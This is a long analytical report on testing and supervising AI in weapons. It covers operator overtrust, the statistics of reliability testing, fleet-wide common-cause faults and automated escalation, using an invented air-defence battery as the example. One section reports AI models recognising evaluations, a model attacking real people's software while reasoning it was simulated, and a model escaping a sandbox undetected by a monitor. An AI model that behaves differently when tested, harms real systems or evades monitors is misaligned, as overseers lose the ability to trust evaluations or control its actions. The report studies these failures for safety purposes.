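|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but those in the online experiment still rated it as better at the task than themselves. In both experiments, people who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer than those who did not.

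These results don't give an error rate for drone crews, because Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create uncertainty, not to resemble military procedure, and the participants were not military specialists. People gave way far less often in the aircraft test than they did to the robot in the drone test, if we assume that the AI's wrong advice in the aircraft test contradicted only half of the first answers. On that assumption, civilians gave way in about 36 percent of conflicts and cadets in about 17 percent. One likely reason is that people in the aircraft test could check the advice against a picture and a guide, while those in the drone test had to rely on memory. Other differences between the tests may also have contributed.

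A more accurate classifier can make this problem worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the battery's designers halve the number of false alarms, they should test the crew again, because it may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### Remedies and their measured effects

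**Showing uncertainty and system health.** The evidence favours showing supervisors how the software reached its advice over showing them a confidence score. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from software that was right 75 percent of the time. They used the advice more accurately when the display explained how the software had assessed each vehicle. Adding the software's confidence did not help. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* left the least informative display out of a similar experiment because it had consistently led to poor results before.

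Information about how thoroughly a system has been tested can help people who know how to use it. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. None of these experiments measured the effect of a warning that equipment has failed, so the evidence for an "IFF not working" alarm comes from accidents such as the one involving the Gettysburg, where the new watch didn't know about the fault.

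**Demanding reasons before consent.** After 2003, the Army gave Patriot a "Weapon Safe" setting that requires operators to consent to each engagement. This prevents the confusion over standby launchers, but an operator can consent without thinking. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which these measures reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. But participants in their own experiments committed to an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Asking the battery's operator to name evidence that doesn't come from the classifier would be a stricter test, though its effect on weapon crews is unmeasured.

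It also takes time for a system to give its reasons and for an operator to read them. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) argue in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that operators who can't understand a recommendation in time may ignore it or accept it blindly. They suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. In the example battery, a log showing that one crew member approved 200 flags in a row would be a reason to investigate.

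**Training with inserted faults.** The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the system's labels. But in a 2006 test of new software and command arrangements, crews still made far too many simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. They had not met their training goals beforehand, so the result doesn't show what good training could achieve. By 2017, similar errors were still occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

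Hawley's team also worked with the Army's air defence school on a course built around deliberate practice, and tried it with an operational Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal describes the results as positive but gives no count of errors before and after the course. The Army then made more training equipment available to units but did little to adopt the teaching method. An assessor of the example battery should ask what share of inserted faults each crew catches and also what share of real attackers it wrongly rejects, because a crew could score perfectly on the faults by refusing to fire at anything.

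**Rotating staff.** Shorter watches are a sensible response to boredom and fatigue, but neither Hawley's accounts nor these experiments measure how much they help. Crews can also lose information at each handover, as happened on the Gettysburg. Rotating people between jobs every year or two probably does harm, because crews never build the expertise that Hawley considers essential.

The two advice experiments suggest that people resist wrong advice better when they can check it. For the battery's operator, a useful second source might be a camera, a flight plan or a call to a neighbouring unit, but not a second screen showing the same classifier's output. The Army added a fire coordination centre at battalion level to give a broader view of the situation, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run engagements. The 2006 test included this centre, and the errors persisted.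 More people and more data therefore don't guarantee a better decision, though the poor training makes it hard to judge the centre.

**Sending the operator fewer objects.** Kaza and colleagues measured the benefit of saving a person's attention for the cases where it helps most. Software sorted batches of 30 objects and passed some to a volunteer. One version sent seven objects per batch without considering what it had observed about them, while the other chose the objects for which a human check was likely to reduce the penalty for errors most. The selective version performed significantly better for the 14 volunteers whose results counted. In simulations, it cut the penalty by at least 15 percent.

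Showing the crew only the tracks that the classifier is unsure about suits an overloaded crew, but it has a serious weakness, because they may never see an airliner that the software confidently labels as hostile. Designers could reduce this risk by sending the crew every track near an air corridor, whatever the classifier's confidence.

### When human judgement adds protection

Supporters of human control argue that people draw on context that software lacks. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that a soldier weighs behaviour and social cues to tell which. Ramos thinks more data and computing power won't give software this kind of judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace.

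The safety argument doesn't depend on whether software could ever acquire such judgement. An operator who is less accurate than the classifier can still improve the outcome by making different mistakes. Suppose that the battery's operator judges flagged tracks as accurately as the decision tree in Kaza and colleagues' experiment. When followed correctly, that tree identified 87 percent of hostile objects and wrongly labelled 4.6 percent of the others as hostile. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the classifier's. On a busy day, the results would be:

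| What the operator does | Attackers engaged, out of 9.9 flagged | Harmless tracks engaged, out of 4.95 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 9.9 | 4.95 |
| Checks every flag | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| Has time to check one flag in three, and approves the rest | 9.5 | 3.4 |

A full check prevents almost five wrong shots but lets 1.3 more attackers through. On a day with one attacker, it prevents about the same number of wrong shots and lets through only 0.13 more attackers on average. Most of the benefit disappears when the operator has to hurry. The benefit would also shrink if the operator relied on the same misleading evidence as the classifier, such as a missing IFF reply.

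Sceptics reply that human approval is only nominal control in the fastest engagements, and that people misidentify targets too. The evidence supports both points. Participants in the drone experiments were wrong about 28 and 35 percent of the time before the robot gave any advice, and even the cadets misidentified 23 percent of aircraft in practice without time pressure. A human pilot's mistake reportedly caused the losses over Kuwait in 2026.

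In another example, from Ramos's own service in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos says software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision. His experience also shows that several human observers can agree and still be wrong, so a second person's check is only as independent as the evidence that person sees.

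The case for human judgement is strongest when people have minutes or hours to decide and can find evidence the software didn't use. This is true of strikes on buildings and many attacks on people on the ground. It may also be true of a single unidentified aircraft approaching the example battery on a quiet night, because the operator can spend half a minute on one track. Ramos's description of the sky as uncluttered is too optimistic for air defence at these heights, where Hawley found that ambiguity was one of Patriot's main problems.

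The sceptics are right that in a mass attack by ballistic missiles, no one can usefully assess each target and requiring approval may only delay the defence. People can still decide beforehand whether to permit automatic fire, against which kinds of object and for how long. During the attack, they can watch for friendly aircraft and faulty equipment.

The raid of six attackers on the battery falls between these cases. An operator who has about 30 seconds and needs 12 seconds per check can examine two tracks properly or glance at all six. If the battery automatically approves firing at the other four, its designers have to justify those shots without counting the operator as a safeguard.

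## How much testing can prove

If the example battery is to fire at attackers its operator has no time to check, its designers need evidence that it will almost never choose the wrong target. The error rates used for the battery so far are invented, but a real programme would have to measure them. The simplest way is to run many trials and count the failures, though even a test with no failures proves less than most people expect.

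### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that a system fails in any one trial with probability p. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, a formula that two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply to software. An engineer who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

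n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p when p is small

| Claim about the failure probability | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

Before the test starts, the engineer should decide how many failures to allow. Extending the test after each failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass, so the real confidence level is below 95 percent.

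Good systems can also fail such a test. A system with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the middle claim requires, still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

Standard 882E labels a failure "improbable" if its probability is below 1 in a million. Supporting that label by testing alone would take almost three million trials without a failure. By the earlier fault tree's estimate, the battery would fire at a friendly aircraft once in 500 busy days. Showing that the rate is no higher would take 1,497 busy days without such a shot, or about four years if every day were busy. Measuring the rate per friendly aircraft instead doesn't shorten the testing, because it would take about 300,000 aircraft, which at 200 a day is also about four years.

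### What a programme can afford

Live firings fall far short of these numbers. Butler and Finelli wrote that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system to be tested. If the battery fired ten interceptors without a failure, the engineer could claim only that the failure probability is below 26 percent. Thirty firings without a failure would lower the limit to about 10 percent. If each firing cost $2 million (another invented figure), including the target drone, 299 firings would cost about $600 million and 2,995 about $6 billion.

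War doesn't supply enough trials either. Even if all 11 engagements by US Patriot units in 2003 had been correct, they would have shown only that the error rate was below 24 percent.

Trials are much cheaper when they don't destroy anything. Testers of the automatic pull-up system for fighters could run 1,670 pull-ups because each one left the aircraft intact. The example battery could track ordinary traffic with its launcher disconnected while the engineer records every shot it would have taken. At 990 harmless tracks on a busy day, it would collect 2,995 in just over three such days. This tests whether the battery would order a wrong shot, but not whether the missile would then hit something else. It also provides no evidence about how often the battery would fail to fire at real attackers, because ordinary traffic doesn't include any.

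### The classic arguments about software

Butler and Finelli considered a much stricter requirement, of the kind that applies to flight controls, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average about once every ten billion hours. A single copy would therefore take an average of 1.1 million years to fail in testing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

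Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first bug was removed to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Tests of a real command-and-control system showed the same diminishing returns. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold, while total testing time grew almost 12-fold, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error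 only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also offer a simple rule for an observer with no other evidence. If a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for at least as long again is about 50 percent. A thousand hours without a failure would therefore give the battery even odds of lasting another thousand, which would do little to reassure an airline that flies past the base every day.

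A supplier may point to its record instead. If all ten of its past projects succeeded, a similar calculation gives about a one in twelve chance that the next one will fall short, even assuming all the projects are alike.

Some useful claims are still possible despite these arguments. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates if a system rarely receives inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. The battery partly fits these conditions because it seldom has to decide whether to launch, but someone still has to establish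 whether each decision was correct.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They rejected the fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, that readers often credit to them. For the example battery, a serious test programme could support a claim of 1 in 1,000 per track, but a claim of 1 in a million would have to rest mostly on something other than trials.

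Standards do not settle what evidence is needed beyond testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still disagreed about what following it proves. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses claiming tiny accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong, though not necessarily through dishonesty.

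### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the software stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI in war.

Repeating a scenario adds little evidence if the software responds the same way each time. If the battery's testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, they might report 3,000 trials without a failure. But if the repeats are nearly identical, those trials provide little more evidence than 30 would. Watching ordinary air traffic has a similar weakness, because many of the same airliners fly the same routes every day.

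Random sampling can still miss a rare case that becomes more common in war. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 10,000 is a damaged jet with a dead transponder, and that the battery fires at every such jet. A random sample of 2,995 peacetime flights has a 74 percent chance of including none of them, so the battery would probably pass. In heavy fighting, one returning aircraft in 100 might be in this condition. The battery would then fire at 1 percent of friendly aircraft, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish.

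An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. If a classifier misses one of every 1,000 kinds of approach, its average miss rate is low only until attackers notice and use that kind every time. No fixed failure probability p describes such a system, and testing it longer under the old conditions won't help. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test results from one environment could not predict reliability in another, even for ordinary software without an opponent.

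Changes to the software undermine the earlier evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. With conventional code, an engineer can argue that a small repair leaves most of the program untouched. Retraining a neural network may change most of its weights at once, so that argument is much harder to make. If the battery's supplier retrained the classifier every month, a strict reading of the formula would require another 2,995 trials each time to keep the 1 in 1,000 claim.

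### Ways to stretch the evidence

A computer can simulate 30,000 engagements overnight, including raids that nobody could stage with real aircraft. But Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the rule or person that decides whether each result was right. A simulator in which every IFF reply arrives could run a million engagements without reproducing what happened on the Gettysburg. If the engineer is only 90 percent sure that the simulator includes everything important, more runs can't by themselves justify much more than 90 percent confidence in the claim.

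**Replaying recorded data** avoids some of this doubt because the clutter, weather and equipment faults are real. The battery's designers could run a new version of the software on every recorded night of radar data and compare its decisions with the old ones. But if the new software would have fired or sent a warning when the old version didn't, the recording can't show how the other aircraft would have responded. It also contains only past aircraft and tactics.

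**A targeted search** uses software to vary the angle, speed, weather and background of a simulated aircraft, moving towards the cases the classifier is most likely to get wrong. This can uncover the damaged-jet failure in hours. The share of searched cases that fail doesn't measure how often the system would fail in use, though, because the search picks difficult cases on purpose. To estimate that, engineers have to multiply the failure rate for each kind of scene by how often that scene will occur, then add up the results. In the example above, the search would show that the battery fires at every damaged jet, but not whether one aircraft in 10,000 or one in 100 will be damaged.

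**Red teams**, people who play the enemy, are the best available substitute for an adaptive opponent. Unlike a fixed test script, they can change tactics when the battery's defences work. A successful red-team attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety, because a real enemy may have more time, better equipment or a different idea. An assessor should ask how long the team had, what it knew about the battery and which tactics the rules of the exercise excluded.

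**Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input, which no number of trials can do. It suits small parts with exact requirements. An engineer might prove that the interlock's software never sends a launch command unless it is receiving a permit signal. The proof doesn't show that the permit signal is correct, or that a technician has connected the right cable. Littlewood and Strigini raised a more basic objection in 1993, that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. By 2011 they thought the methods had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

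Combining these methods is better than relying on any one of them, because their weaknesses differ. But the results still can't be merged into a single number for the formula. For example, an engineer can't count 30,000 simulated runs and 30 live firings as 30,030 trials.

### The gap between simulated and real performance

A classifier tested on its own can make many more errors on real images than on simulated ones. The radar-image networks that Rainey and colleagues compared made errors on up to 31 percent of real images from familiar angles, but on at most 9 percent of simulated ones. The experiment tested only recognition, so it doesn't show how much to adjust simulation results for a complete weapon.

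Combat experience suggests that the gap can also be large for whole systems. Anduril sent its Ghost and Altius drones to Ukraine, where both struggled against Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril said that everyone had trouble with jamming early in the war, and that an updated model addressed the problem. These accounts are not a controlled comparison of tests with combat.

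The battery's designers could measure the gap between their simulator and reality by using the simulator to predict the results of live trials before running them. Thirty live trials would reliably reveal only a large error. If the simulator predicted a failure rate of 1 percent and the true rate was 10 percent, there would be a 96 percent chance of at least one failure in the thirty trials. If the true rate was 3 percent, there would still be a 40 percent chance of seeing no failures, and the simulator would then appear sound.

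### Recent tests that went wrong

Several US tests of autonomous boats and drones went badly in 2025. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had run into its side, flown over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

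A person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. Testing each program alone might not have exposed the communication problem. The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the incidents.

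In May 2025, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped automatically after failing to follow instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's account of a follow-up report in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was corrected and checked at once. The Navy said personnel had handled the exercise safely. Stopping may have been a sensible safe state for those boats, but a later collision shows that a stationary boat is safe only if the boats around it can avoid it.

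Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground in an Air Force test in Florida in November 2025, and that another spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. The Daily Upside reports that one of the company's interceptor drones had crashed in August, starting a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

Anduril replied that "we do fail … a lot" and that failing is how it improves its products. According to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, it argued that the reports picked out a few incidents from the thousands of tests that more than 200 engineers run each year at six sites. The company said that engineers had fixed the boats' software fault before testing resumed. It also said that 13 Army units had flown its Ghost X helicopter drone for more than 1,200 hours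 in a year and praised its reliability.

The company is right that a crash in development can be a sign of useful testing, since a programme that never records a failure may be avoiding hard conditions. But readers can't calculate a failure rate from the company's figures, because it gave flight hours without results and Reuters could not find out how many Altius test flights had failed. Hours flown on different software versions and in different conditions also can't simply be added together.

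Anduril also argued that an "85 percent solution" available now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That depends on what happens in the other 15 percent of cases. A reconnaissance drone that lands in a field wastes money and leaves a unit without pictures, but an air-defence battery that correctly identified only 85 percent of the aircraft around an airbase would be a disaster. The published incidents mostly concern control and propulsion, so they are almost no evidence of how often these systems would choose the wrong target.

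### The Pentagon's operational test office

Makers and the officers who buy from them both have reasons to want a weapon to pass its tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to judge weapons more independently, by overseeing tests in which ordinary crews use them in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law, and that it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The 2026 budget request then proposed the two-thirds cut mentioned earlier.

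The case for the cuts has some merit because the armed services run their own operational tests, and soldiers can die while they wait for a weapon that already works. If the Pentagon showed that the office had found few serious faults that the services' own testers had missed, the extra layer would be hard to justify.

Congress may meanwhile give the office more work. According to Liang, a Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would have the office make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Such tests cost more than scripted ones because they need skilled people to play the enemy and enough time for them to change tactics. The office could not easily take on this work with a third of its budget. More testing would help only if developers acted on the results, which they did not fully do with Patriot.

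### Models that recognise tests

Testing is also difficult for targeting software that uses general-purpose models, because some of these models can tell a test from ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that warning, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

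In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

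Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model makes a dangerous targeting error in 1 percent of real cases but none when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. It would have about a 55 percent chance of completing 299 trials without an error, because only about 60 of the trials would test its normal behaviour. If it recognised none of the tests, that chance would be 5 percent.

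How much test awareness changes a model's behavior is uncertain. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's audit linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. But the company said little about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. The battery's classifier, which only labels tracks, is much less likely to be affected by test awareness.

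Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In targeting software, a similar error could lead a model to treat a real strike list as an exercise.

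Monitoring the model in use only partly solves the problem. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute switched off models' safeguards in one test: it asked Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, and earlier models to break out of a restricted computer environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

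Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by mixing test cases into ordinary work, with the same formats, documents and workload. They can also check whether the model's error rate differs between the test cases and the ordinary work. They should not excuse a harmful action just because the model's reasoning described the situation as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such actions as important evidence of a real failure.

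## How one fault can spread to many weapons or start an escalation

All 100 batteries that run the example battery's software share any fault that survives testing, and a bad update or an intruder may introduce another. A wrong shot by one battery might kill a friendly pilot, but a much larger disaster requires the error to spread, repeat or provoke a response. An automatic weapon may fire repeatedly before anyone intervenes, and an opponent's automated systems may respond before commanders on either side know what happened. In the worst case, a false warning leads a government to believe that a nuclear attack is under way.

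### The same flaw in every copy

In a common-cause failure, several components or weapons fail for the same reason. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's grid power, and waves more than 40 feet high then came over its 30-foot walls and flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators. Nearly all the generators stood on low ground, so having 13 of them gave little protection against a flood.

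A single software fault can disable many aircraft at once. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, according to a retired general whom Scharre cites. Flying in a group gave them no protection, because every aircraft had the same undetected fault and crossing the line triggered it in all of them.

Suppose that each of the 100 batteries has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a wrong engagement. On average, one battery somewhere makes this error every ten days. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more batteries fail on the same day is

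P(10 or more) ≈ C(100, 10) × 0.001^10 × 0.999^90 ≈ 2 × 10^−17

Here C(100, 10) is the number of ways to pick ten batteries out of 100, about 17 trillion. Even so, the result is so small that such a day is practically impossible.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each battery's risk comes from a cause that strikes all of them at once. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The shared cause has a 1 in 20,000 chance of striking on any day, or about 1.8 percent a year. The average number of wrong engagements in 1,000 days is still 100, with 95 from independent causes and five from the shared cause.

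| Share of risk from a common cause | Average wrong engagements a year | Chance that all 100 fail together within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.5 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1% | 36.5 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 5% | 36.5 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 20% | 36.5 | 7% | 52% |

An assessor can't easily use mishap records to tell these fleets apart. A fleet with a 5 percent share still has an 83 percent chance of going ten years without a mass failure. The assessor therefore has to look for shared causes in the design, such as common training data, maps, clocks and suppliers.

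The calculation is crude, because a real shared cause might affect only the batteries that encounter a certain aircraft or kind of weather. It also spreads the risk evenly over time, although the first day of a war is more dangerous because many batteries then face unfamiliar conditions at once.

### Bad updates and intrusions

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A similar update could shut down all 100 batteries and leave their bases undefended. An update that made the classifier flag tracks too readily could cause the batteries to fire at friendly aircraft.

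An intruder could cause the same kinds of failure on purpose. Scharre argues that enemies would have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons against their owners, and that a weakness in one weapon probably exists in every identical one. The daily probabilities above don't apply to failures caused by an intruder, because the intruder can wait for the day when a failure would do the most damage.

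### How much damage before someone stops it

Scharre's central argument is about damage potential, his term for the harm a faulty system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the weapon's power, speed of attack, ammunition supply and range, and on how long people take to intervene. He compares four radar-hunting weapons, including two hypothetical drones, and assumes that all four have the same faulty targeting software.

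| Weapon | What the operator decides | What one faulty weapon could hit | When people can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM homing missile | Which radar to attack | One wrong target near the intended one, in a flight of about 4.5 minutes | Before the next launch |
| Harpy loitering munition | Which area to search | One wrong target anywhere in a wide area, over more than 2.5 hours | Before the next launch, though it may be impossible to recall those in the air |
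| Drone that needs approval | Whether to attack each radar it finds | One wrong target per approval | Before each attack |
| Drone that attacks without approval | Which area to search | As many wrong targets as it has missiles | Possibly not until it has used them all |

The same reasoning applies to the example battery when it fires automatically:

wrong shots before someone intervenes = firing rate × time to intervene, up to the number of interceptors

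Suppose each battery holds 16 interceptors and can launch one every ten seconds (both figures are also invented). If a shared fault makes all 100 batteries treat friendly aircraft as hostile and crews stop them after a minute, each battery could launch six interceptors, for a total of 600. If crews took about five minutes, the time that passed before the cease-fire order in the Gettysburg case, the batteries could launch all 1,600. These are upper limits, because each battery would need enough friendly aircraft within range.

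Scharre assumes that a person can recognise the failure and knows how to stop it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, questions whether teams of people and machines are enough to prevent unintended harm. Automation can increase an operator's workload, and interactions inside a complex system may stay hidden until it is too late. Scharre accepts much of this, noting that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

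He also credits Patriot's operators with preventing the 2003 errors from growing into mass shoot-downs. The crews did regain control, but a misunderstood order still led to a second shoot-down nine days after the first. Nobody can know how many aircraft Patriot would have hit without operators.

Another premise is that people make different mistakes, while identical machines repeat the same one. This is persuasive when people have separate information, but weaker when they all rely on the same software or have had the same training, as the Patriot crews had. Several reviewers also failed to correct the outdated entry for the school in Minab. Requiring approval for each shot still limits how fast an error can spread, even if the operator approves every shot without thinking.

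Scharre also relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to this theory, accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part quickly affects others. The theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, which an official deciding whether to field a weapon needs to know. It fits a system that fails every ten years as well as one that fails every 10,000 years.

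The argument is most convincing for a whole fleet, because it then depends only on shared software and a delay before anyone intervenes. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. A commander could therefore have to choose between fewer wrong engagements on average and a lower risk of many wrong engagements in a short time.

### When opposing systems react to each other

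Two automated forces could escalate a conflict even if each one works as its designers intended. If both sides' systems respond to an attack within ten seconds, and each response is 1.5 times as large as the attack before it, the sixth response, after a minute, is about 11 times the size of the original attack. The twelfth, after two minutes, is about 130 times as large. If each response is only 0.8 times as large as the attack before it, the exchange dies out. Neither side can calculate in advance which will happen, because it doesn't know the other's rules.

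UNIDIR's paper calls such an interaction a "flash war". No flash war has been well documented, so the nearest evidence comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 percent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. US regulators found that a fund had started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 S&P 500 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9 percent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' software bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to other high-frequency traders. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

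By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a report in the financial trade publication FOW. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

Researchers disagree about how much of the crash this one program caused. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official at the futures regulator called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined.

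Regulators responded by adding more trading halts. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange if its price moves by 10 percent within five minutes. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Sudden price swings still occurred, and on one day in August 2015 they triggered the halts more than 1,000 times.

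The comparison with war fails mainly because no authority can make both sides stop at once. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, so no trader loses by obeying. If only one army stops firing, it may lose its aircraft while the enemy keeps attacking. A missile strike also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades after the crash.

The comparison overstates the danger of war in one respect. Missiles take time to arrive and launchers run out of them, so commanders may have minutes to intervene. Automated jamming and attacks on computer networks lack these physical limits and could escalate much faster.

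### False warnings of a nuclear attack

Three Cold War incidents show how people recognised false warnings when the stakes were highest.

| Date | What the warning system reported | Cause | What stopped the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data from a training exercise entered the live US warning system | Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles |
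| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles heading for the United States | A faulty computer chip in communications equipment | The numbers made little sense, command posts saw different figures, and the sensors had detected no attack |
| 26 September 1983 | Five US missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was an error |

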